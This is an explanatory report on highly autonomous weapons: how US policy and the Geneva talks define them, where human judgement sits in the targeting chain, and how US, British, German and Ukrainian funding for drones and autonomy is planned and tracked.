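# Autonomous Weapons: Military Funding, Long-Range Strikes and Human Judgement in Targeting

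## What is a highly autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon can pick out a target and attack it without any further decision by a person after someone switches it on. For decades, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and since the early 1990s Israel has had a drone, the Harpy, that searches for enemy radars and dives on them. Newer autonomous weapons are mostly small drones that use cameras and image-recognition software to look for vehicles or troops. Governments are asking for far more money for such weapons, often for use at long range, and much of the argument about them is over how much a person still decides before they strike.

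Most drones and long-range missiles in use today fall outside that definition because a person steers them or chooses their targets. "Highly autonomous" is a looser term, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons has no category of that name. A weapon is highly autonomous to the extent that software, rather than a person, selects the specific target it hits.

### The definitions, and how far anyone agrees on them

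Much of the public debate uses terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines these terms by what the operator does rather than the machine's sophistication.

- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
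- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with a person watching, who can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Many writers call these "human in the loop", "out of the loop" and "on the loop" respectively. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. No new text appears to be public, so this section uses the 2023 definitions.

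Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts because the operator has selected those tanks, but a particular model of tank does not, because software would then select which ones to attack. Some homing missiles are borderline cases because they lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on, so their classification depends on the crew's tactics as much as on the missile.

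States have not agreed on a definition, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted in March. The closest to an agreed definition comes from a group of government experts who met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Delegates had argued over individual words. The chair put "identify" back into the text, although some feared that it would narrow the scope, and dropped an attempt to define "lethal", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

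The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Just before the adoption, the chair called the description a "working characterization", and Turkey accepted it only as a description that would not prejudge later understandings, according to another United Nations transcript. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's members agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to rules. The description governments share is therefore not binding.

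The Geneva chair and the Pentagon distinguish a group of targets from a class of targets in much the same way. They disagree about weapons that could act alone but that armies do not allow to. The Pentagon's definitions mix ability and intention. An autonomous weapon "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator selected. A drone with its autonomy switched off might meet both definitions. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, may be an example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal and policy analysis from July 2026, describes the drone as able to carry out a whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of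 what makes it autonomous. The Geneva chair took the opposite view and stated on record that only capability matters, whatever the designers intended. On that reading, an Altius that can select and engage targets by itself would count as autonomous, however cautiously its owners used it.

### The kill chain

US military doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. A hidden missile launcher makes a convenient example.

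1. Find. A satellite or drone picks up something in a wood that might be a launcher. A person may choose where to look, and software may sift thousands of images for the right shape.
2. Fix. Someone, or some program, works out exactly where the object is and whether it really is a launcher.
3. Track. Sensors follow it as it moves. Software does most of this already, though a commander may have to decide whether one launcher is worth tying up a drone.
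4. Target. This is the decision to attack this object, now, with this weapon, in view of the orders in force and the civilians nearby. A person may make it or may leave it to software.
5. Engage. An operator may press the button and even steer the weapon all the way in. Software may time the shot and guide the last few seconds of flight.
6. Assess. Analysts, or software that compares images from before and after, establish what the strike did. A person may then decide whether to strike again.

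Software can do nearly all of this without making a weapon autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense lets semi-autonomous weapons acquire, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected, time the firing and home in on them. The operator only has to decide which individual target or specific group to attack. This decision, the fourth step, therefore separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, and a weapon with very advanced software can still be semi-autonomous.

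A person still decides to send an autonomous weapon, and usually chooses an area, a period and a type of target beforehand, but does not choose the specific object that the weapon hits. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the US requirement for "human judgment" as a person assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

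### Five weapons on the scale

A remotely piloted drone belongs at the bottom of the scale of autonomy. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single small attack drone in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Such a drone is semi-autonomous at most. If the operator guides the munition by hand to the target, the directive does not cover it. By the paper's figures, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of that war. Most of these drones still need a link to an operator.

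A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates is semi-autonomous. Planners choose the target, and the missile steers itself there. It does not search for targets, and it hits the building at those coordinates even if the building has changed hands since launch.

Loitering munitions, the expendable drones that wait over an area before diving on a target, can fall into any of the categories. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 by remote control and gave up control only for the final dive, at a target they had already picked. The Harpy attacks whatever enemy radar it detects, so Just Security considers it arguably autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called that full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. An operator may choose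 a target before contact drops, so the lack of a data link does not settle whether the drones were fully autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, as autonomous from start to finish. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

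A ship's automatic air defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is a supervised autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer assesses the threat, and the gun fires. A sailor watches and can stop it. The Pentagon accepts this use and exempts supervised defences of crewed ships from its most senior level of review, provided that they fire at objects rather than people and the attack is too fast or too large for humans to handle.

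A swarm of drones whose commander has drawn a box on a map and entered "tanks" is at the top of the scale. It is an autonomous weapon because the commander has specified a type of target rather than a specific group. If the same swarm is given one particular formation to attack, it becomes semi-autonomous, at least on paper. Just Security describes a case in which this distinction quickly becomes hard to apply. A brigade launches its swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If the software has to work out which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, it is hard to see how the operator is still selecting the targets.

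### Space, time and software

People call weapons "distant" in three senses, which vary independently: the space between operator and target, the time between the last human decision and the impact, and the number of software steps between operator and target. A software step is a point at which a program's output determines what happens next and nobody checks it.

| Weapon | Space | Time | Software steps |
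|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A few kilometres to thousands | Seconds | Few; the operator picks the target on a screen |
| Cruise missile to fixed coordinates | Often over 1,000 km | Up to a few hours | Navigation only |
| Loitering munition | A few kilometres to hundreds | Seconds if an operator picks the target, otherwise up to hours | From homing alone to the whole search |
| Ship's air defence gun | A few kilometres | Seconds to hours after a sailor selects automatic mode | Detecting, judging the threat, aiming, firing |
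| Swarm with an area and a target type | A few kilometres to hundreds | Minutes to hours | Searching, recognising, sharing out targets, diving |

Long range and autonomy are separate properties of a weapon. A pilot on another continent can watch a truck through a drone's camera and hold fire until the last moment. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine hit airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters whose operators still chose the final targets by hand, although the drones could continue by themselves if the signal failed. A ship's gun, by contrast, defends the ship at short range, but it is automated because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, leaving little time to respond. Distance can still encourage an army to use autonomous weapons, because radio links fail over long distances.

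The facts behind a decision to fire can change before the weapon arrives. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes two hours to cover 1,600 kilometres. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. The ICRC presents this as a danger of autonomous weapons, but the same mistake could happen with a slow semi-autonomous missile and any target whose status changes. Landmines are the extreme case, because a mine can kill years after it is laid. Mines need no software to do this, and the directive does not cover them.

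### Is targeting software part of the weapon?

In all of these categories, the weapon is the thing that flies or fires. Bondar and Mande think this is out of date. They point out that the Pentagon's test is based on what a system does, and that software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike them is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. They would count any "agent" that can do this without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. In support, they cite the White House memorandum of June 2026, which describes AI as a stack of layers and requires that people be able to monitor and correct the AI systems as well as the munitions. They argue that if the definition covered only munitions, the safeguards would not apply to the layer where the lethal choice is made.

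The text of the directive suggests the opposite. It applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes other autonomous systems, and under its definition an autonomous weapon must both select and engage targets. A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. If an officer approves one target from its list and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates, an operator has selected the target, so the missile remains semi-autonomous, even if the officer spent ten seconds on the entry and never saw the images behind it. The missile's row in the table would look quite different, though, with a long series of software steps between the launcher in the wood and the person who approved the strike.

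CSIS has the stronger argument where software gives the order to fire. The program and the drones it commands together select and engage targets, and it would be odd to exclude them from the definition because the program runs on a server. The December 2025 text from Geneva refers to a combination of weapons and technological components, which seems broad enough to include them. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than their own definition. It would cover software that only advises, and perhaps software that decides which unit gets ammunition first. They expect software to select and engage targets without an operator "soon", so the dispute is partly about systems that do not exist yet.

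Just Security proposes keeping the present categories and having the Pentagon specify which one covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. Until the Pentagon does so, an army could let software do most of the work of choosing targets and still correctly report that every weapon it fired was semi-autonomous.

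## How much is the United States spending on autonomous weapons?

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that tests and develops drones and autonomous systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. By 8 December Congress had enacted none of that request, and the spending bills before it would give DAWG between $1 billion and $4 billion. The money is for many kinds of drones, including ones that a person steers, so these sums do not measure spending on weapons that select their own targets.

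### From Replicator to DAWG

DAWG grew out of Replicator, a programme the Biden administration started in 2023 to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. The Pentagon called the drones "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. In late 2025 it moved Replicator to Special Operations Command, where the programme became DAWG, according to DroneXL (2026). Some official papers call the office the Defense Autonomous Working Group.

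In April 2026, Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder". Its staff test companies' drones and the software that coordinates them, giving the makers feedback as they do so. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reported that Hurst expected the army, navy and air force to carry out many of the resulting programmes. DAWG's budget would therefore pay for a good deal of work outside DAWG.

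The fiscal 2027 request appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It is also larger than the entire defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).

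### Why officials cite different totals

The Pentagon sought $1 billion of the $54.6 billion through its regular budget and the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations bills. Officials often cite only the $53.6 billion.

The figure of $75 billion includes other weapons. At the April briefing, Hurst said that the Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Contested logistics means supplying troops while an enemy attacks the supply lines. He added $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to fly with piloted fighters. The total is $74.6 billion, which news reports rounded up and described as money for drones and defences against them.

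That description is imprecise. The $21 billion includes munitions and aircraft as well as counter-drone systems, and according to Ars Technica, the $53.6 billion already includes some counter-drone defences for US bases. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore does not separate spending on attack from spending on defence.

### How large is the increase?

DAWG's full request is about 242 times what the office received the year before. This ratio exaggerates the growth in US spending on drones because it compares a request with money that Congress had granted, and because it starts from the budget of one small, new office when the rest of the Pentagon was already buying drones.

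A fairer comparison uses the requests for the whole department. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and another $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop.

| What the comparison covers | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, full request | $225.9 million received | $54.6 billion requested | 242 times |
| DAWG, regular budget only | $225.9 million received | $1.0 billion requested | 4.4 times |
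| Autonomy across the Pentagon | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion requested | 4 times |
| Autonomy, counter-drone systems and related weapons | $16.5 billion requested | $74.6 billion requested | 4.5 times |

The department-wide figures do not match exactly either. A 2026 total for "autonomous systems" would naturally include uncrewed combat aircraft, which Hurst counted in the $21 billion for 2027 rather than in the $53.6 billion. The 2027 figures also include logistics and munitions that may have been in other parts of the 2026 budget. Either way, the increase is roughly fourfold, which is very large for a single year but far less than 242-fold.

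The DAWG request brought together a lot of drone spending, but it left some out. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), a September analysis for lawmakers, lists separate requests of about $430 million for uncrewed surface vessels and $580 million for uncrewed undersea vehicles.

### From a request to a payment

The President's budget request is only a proposal. Congress then passes two kinds of annual law. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and approves programmes up to stated amounts, but the money comes from an appropriations act. The Pentagon "obligates" the money when it signs a contract, and spends it when it pays the contractor, which may be years later.

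By December, Congress had made the most progress on authorisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the authorisation bill in June, and the House had passed another in July. Both would authorise the $1 billion that the Pentagon had sought for DAWG in the regular budget. The Senate committee's version would also limit DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier authorisation acts had required.

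On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text of the act, and the House released a version the same day. Both versions totalled $1.141 trillion for defence but still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The act was therefore close to final but not yet law, and passing it would still give DAWG no new money.

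The appropriations bills were further behind. In June the House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defences against small drones. Senate appropriators did not publish their bill until November. It would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, including "additional" sums of $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force. It is unclear from the summary whether DAWG's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request. DAWG would get $4 billion if it does, about 18 times its 2026 budget, and otherwise $3 billion, about 13 times. The committee also spread the money across the services, so DAWG might not control all of it.

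Meanwhile the Pentagon was funded under a stopgap law that expired on 11 December. Stopgaps generally hold programmes to the previous year's rate, which for DAWG would be $225.9 million a year. Lawmakers often follow one stopgap with another, and Hurst said in September that final budget decisions would probably come in the new calendar year, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026).

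### The $53.6 billion in the reconciliation bill

About 98 per cent of DAWG's request depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed and may never pass. The Pentagon requested a total of $350 billion through that bill. On 12 November, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to move the package "IMMEDIATELY", before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Yet *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reported that the main obstacles had come from Trump's own party. In July, House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defence. The House adopted that framework by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on a framework before the midterm elections.

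Even the smaller package might include little money for DAWG. The whole $60 billion is barely more than the office's share of the original request, and most of it would go towards the costs of the war with Iran, particularly replacing munitions, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept lobbying for the full $350 billion, which he called a minimum, according to Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026). John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said it was an "open question" whether the votes existed, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought that any bill would have to be smaller and address the shortfall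 that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On this evidence, DAWG is unlikely to get close to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that Hurst gave several reasons for taking the risk. He said reconciliation money gives the Pentagon more time to sign contracts, and that it suits both what he called a one-time boost and technology that changes quickly, such as drones.

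Senate appropriators disagreed with the general approach. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that companies invest in factories and research when they expect steady orders, which one-time funding cannot guarantee. They called requesting one-time money for multi-year missile contracts "at best, a contradiction in terms". They also noted that stopgap funding laws do not extend programmes that Congress funded through reconciliation.

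Hurst's case is stronger for drones than for missiles, because an office that tries new drones every few weeks can use money without a tight deadline, while a missile factory may make much the same product for a decade. That flexibility only helps if the money arrives, and Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the drone effort, told an audience in September that DAWG might not get the full sum and would lose momentum if it did not get "something".

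The Pentagon's fallback was to ask appropriators to move its priorities into the regular budget, which would mean cutting or delaying other programmes. Senate appropriators did some of this in November, when they included nearly $69 billion that the Pentagon had sought through reconciliation. They kept their total just below the regular request, so they had to spend less elsewhere.

The senators gave drones much lower priority than missiles. The Pentagon sought $43.4 billion through reconciliation for new multi-year munitions contracts, and the senators provided $40.6 billion, or 93 per cent. For Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system for the United States, they provided $9.4 billion of the $17.5 billion requested. DAWG's $3 billion was less than 6 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted for it from reconciliation. The senators want to build more of the drone effort into the regular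 budget, but much more slowly than the Pentagon proposed.

### How fast the Pentagon can spend

Money approved by Congress can take a long time to reach contracts. In July 2025 Congress provided about $152 billion for national defence through the previous reconciliation law. Almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate appropriators, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations.

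The Pentagon had meant to go faster. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) reported that it could legally use the money until September 2029 but planned to allocate as much as possible by 30 September 2026, partly because a Democratic Congress could try to take back whatever remained uncommitted. Signed contracts are much harder to undo, so if Congress did approve a large sum for DAWG, officials would have the same political incentive to sign them quickly, even though Hurst valued reconciliation for allowing them to wait.

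Cushman reported in *Pentagon Budget 2026* that the 2025 law also included $15 billion to expand production of low-cost weapons and related technology. That sum included money for factories and artificial intelligence, and some of it could be used to buy long-range cruise missiles. It is much more than DAWG's 2026 budget, so counting only DAWG's spending would miss most of the recent money for low-cost weapons.

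The money in the 2025 reconciliation law is difficult to trace. An annual appropriations act comes with tables that tie each sum to a budget line. The Congressional Research Service found that the 2025 law had no such tables, and that for some items Congress did not specify whether the money was for research, purchases or construction. Some members of Congress questioned whether the Pentagon's plans matched what they had passed. A second large reconciliation bill written in the same way would make DAWG's funding difficult to trace too.

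### What the money would buy

According to Ars Technica, the $53.6 billion would pay for producing and buying drones, training operators, building a logistics network to keep drones supplied, and defending more US military sites against enemy drones. Operator training is included because most drones still need operators. Hurst said the broader sum for drones and counter-drone systems would go into existing systems and technologies, with separate funding for the industrial base.

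The Pentagon classed the whole DAWG request as research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's planning of forces and resources, defended this by saying that drone designs change within weeks. He said the Pentagon can buy equipment with research money but typically does not buy a large batch of one item.

This makes the request hard to examine. The Congressional Research Service lists a request of $5.9 billion for 785 Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles, but for DAWG it lists two sums of money and no quantities. Members of Congress can therefore ask why the navy needs that many Tomahawks, but they have no comparable number of drones to question.

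The totals also do not show how much would pay for weapons that select their own targets. The Pentagon's budget categories do not follow the definitions in its policy on autonomy. A purchase order might not identify these weapons either, because a drone like the Altius, which might act alone or wait for an operator's decision, would cost the same either way. A software update could also let a drone that the Pentagon bought for remote control choose its own targets.

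Some relevant spending is also outside DAWG's budget. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" through reconciliation, and the regular bills contain no money for it. Some military AI is decision support rather than a weapon. Hurst's $21 billion includes the collaborative combat aircraft. An estimate based on DAWG's budget alone could therefore be too high, because that budget includes training, supply and remotely piloted drones, or too low, because it leaves out autonomy in other programmes.

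Much of the money for long-range strikes is in the missile budget. Besides money for Tomahawks, the Pentagon requested about $930 million for the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, a group of new low-cost cruise missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to raise the regular-budget part of that request from $580 million to $1.43 billion, enough for 3,000 missiles. This counts as spending on long-range weapons, but including it in a total for autonomous weapons would inflate that total, because cruise missiles that fly to fixed coordinates are only semi-autonomous.

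### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems. The Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and have some powers that normally belong to a military service. Special Operations Command, DAWG's parent, already has a similar arrangement, with its own authority to buy equipment.

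Hegseth gave the job of building it to a team called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. The longbow stands for cheap drones that could beat expensive older weapons. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems.

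In a one-page memo dated 30 November, the two men set 1 October 2027 as the date for "initial operational capability", when a new organisation can begin to do its job. They planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They also wanted the services to create career fields for robotics, which would give specialists a path to promotion.

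Hegseth cannot create the whole command alone, because a new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed giving the Pentagon the option to create one for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers. That might be enough to open a headquarters and coordinate existing units, but not to create the command Hegseth described.

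Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the Pentagon was counting on the doubtful reconciliation bill to fund the command's launch as well. AUTOWARCOM could therefore formally meet its deadline with far fewer drones than its planners expected.

AUTOWARCOM's name uses "autonomous" more broadly than the word's strict meaning. West and Strasiser described the command's mission in terms of "unmanned capabilities". US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, had already announced its own autonomous warfare command in the spring. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms". Neither description implies that most of the weapons will select their own targets.

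### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon is seeking more money for drones while facing a proposed cut of about two-thirds to its operational testing office. The office oversees trials that test whether a weapon works when ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, and it reports the results to Congress. The services run most of the trials themselves, so testing would continue after the cut, but with fewer independent people to check the plans and challenge the results.

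For a weapon that selects its own targets, those trials have to establish how often the software picks the wrong object and whether smoke, decoys or unfamiliar terrain make errors more frequent. A software update can change those results. If designs change every few weeks, as Whitney said, testers will have to retest the same weapon repeatedly.

DAWG also runs tests, but its job is to find promising technology and help companies improve it. Its staff have reason to want the drones to succeed, so their feedback is useful to manufacturers but can't replace an independent evaluation.

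The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test hubs, corridors for testing small drones, and the operational testing office's deputy directors and annual reports. The hubs and corridors would help developers by giving them more places to fly, but they would not replace lost evaluators.

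If Congress granted the full drone request and accepted the cut, spending on autonomy would roughly quadruple while the testing office shrank to a third of its size. The office would then oversee about 12 times as much spending relative to its size. Its workload would not grow in proportion, since buying 1,000 more of a drone that testers have already examined creates little new work. Under the Senate appropriators' more modest plan for DAWG, spending would outgrow testing capacity by much less, but the office would still have to examine a growing variety of drones with a third of its former resources.

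## Who else is paying for autonomous weapons?

Britain plans to spend more than £5 billion over four years on uncrewed and autonomous systems. Germany has approved first contracts worth about €840 million for loitering munitions. Ukraine's draft 2027 budget includes 2.3 trillion hryvnias, or about $51 billion, for weapons and equipment of every kind. China and Russia publish no comparable figures. Private investors put $9.3 billion into two companies, Anduril and Helsing, between June 2025 and July 2026.

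None of these governments publishes how much it spends on weapons that select their own targets. Most of the money described below is for drones in general, including remotely piloted ones.

### United Kingdom

The British figure comes from the UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. The £5 billion is about 1.7 per cent of the £298 billion the government plans to spend on defence in those years. It includes £1.5 billion for a "Hybrid Navy" of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.6 billion for army drones and Project ASGARD, a targeting system that uses AI.

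Much of this will not buy weapons. The UK Government's press release on the plan, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, lists mine-hunting drones, up to 24 surveillance drones and a test centre in Swindon alongside small attack drones. The army is also due to have up to 24 armed drones flying with its Apache helicopters by 2030. The government calls these "autonomous" but does not say whether they will choose targets or only fly themselves. One of the few precise sums is £50 million over 12 months for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, and for interceptors that bring down other drones.

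The plan's headline sums overlap, so adding them would count some purchases twice. A separate total of more than £20 billion for the army's "lethality" includes autonomous systems. The £11.1 billion for munitions includes "one-way effectors", weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, but the £5 billion in the press release also includes one-way attack drones. There is also £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Anyone who regards targeting software as part of the weapon would count at least some of that money too.

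An earlier British announcement had almost the same headline figure. The UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* described a package under the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, with a little over £4 billion for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for lasers and other directed-energy weapons. Planned spending on autonomy therefore seems to have grown by roughly £1 billion between the two announcements, although they may not cover exactly the same period.

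All of this is still a plan, and the ministers who launched it have been replaced. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a review by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, noted in September that Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting had replaced Dan Jarvis as defence secretary. The Ministry of Defence must report to Parliament every year, starting by July 2027, on progress and changes to the plan. The first report should give the first official indication of how much of the £5 billion has been committed in contracts.

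### Germany

Germany's figures are narrower and easier to interpret, because they cover one type of weapon, the loitering munition. In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved contracts of €268 million each for two start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus are both intended first for a German armoured brigade in Lithuania. In April the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall signed a contract for a third model, the FV-014, with a first order of about €300 million, according to a company press release in Joint Forces News' *Bundeswehr Orders Rheinmetall FV-014 Loitering Munitions* (2026).

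Defense News reports that these munitions use AI to propose targets but attack only when an operator approves. That makes them semi-autonomous when used this way.

The much larger sums reported in the German press are ceilings. The defence ministry's original scheme could have reached €4.4 billion. The committee capped it at €1 billion per supplier and required a report before any further purchase, according to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*. Defense News described the €1 billion as an optional addition to each contract rather than a cap on the contract's total value. By April the government was planning a framework contract of up to €2.4 billion for Rheinmetall, according to Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026), even though a senior member of the committee had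 said in February that all three companies would get equal treatment. Such a contract sets the terms on which a government may buy but does not oblige it to spend the maximum.

The Bundestag allows the German army to buy loitering munitions in bulk only after they pass qualification, the formal tests of whether a weapon meets its specification. By mid-November both the HX-2 and the Virtus had hit hard targets with live warheads, but qualification was not finished, and firm orders under the first contracts covered only the munitions needed for it (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reported that the procurement office still expected initial deliveries and troop training before the end of the year.

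The Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026) puts the defence ministry's budget for 2027 at €109.75 billion. The three first contracts together come to less than 1 per cent of that, and Germany will pay for them over more than one year.

### Ukraine

Ukraine almost certainly devotes a larger share of its military effort to drones than Britain or Germany, but its budget does not show how much. The government's September draft budget for 2027 allocated 4.885 trillion hryvnias to defence and security, about 44 per cent of the country's expected output, according to h.ua's *Уряд схвалив проєкт держбюджету на 2027 рік* (2026). That was 12 per cent more than in 2026. Troops' pay would take 1.8 trillion, and 2.3 trillion would go to weapons and equipment, a budget line that groups drones with shells, vehicles and missiles. A revised draft in late November also put defence spending at almost 5 trillion,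 according to UNN's *Погіршення прогнозу зростання ВВП та 70 млрд євро непокритих потреб* (2026).

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian defense minister sets goals for 2027*, reported that defence minister Yevhenii Khmara said in December that the army had found only €110 billion of the €150 billion it needed for 2027. Foreign governments also supply some of Ukraine's weapons directly, and the prime minister expects at least 1 trillion hryvnias' worth of equipment and supplies from them in 2027. Britain alone spends £3 billion a year on military support for Ukraine. A drone that Britain buys for Ukraine could be counted in British spending even though it is part of Ukraine's arsenal.

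According to the British press release, Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month, or 2.4 million a year at that rate. Most are small, cheap and steered by a pilot, so this number is a poor guide to spending on autonomy.

### China, Russia and the European Union

China publishes a total for its defence budget but not what it spends on drones or military AI. Research institutes such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute adjust the total upwards by estimating military costs that China records elsewhere, such as paramilitary forces and some research. This gives a better estimate of all Chinese military spending, but it doesn't show how much went to any one technology. Analysts who study drones therefore rely on tenders, patents, academic papers and the aircraft that appear at parades and trade fairs. These sources can show what China is interested in, and sometimes what it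 has built, but not how many drones it bought or at what price. Military spending is also hard to separate from civilian spending, because China has a huge civilian drone industry and the same factory or research grant may support both.

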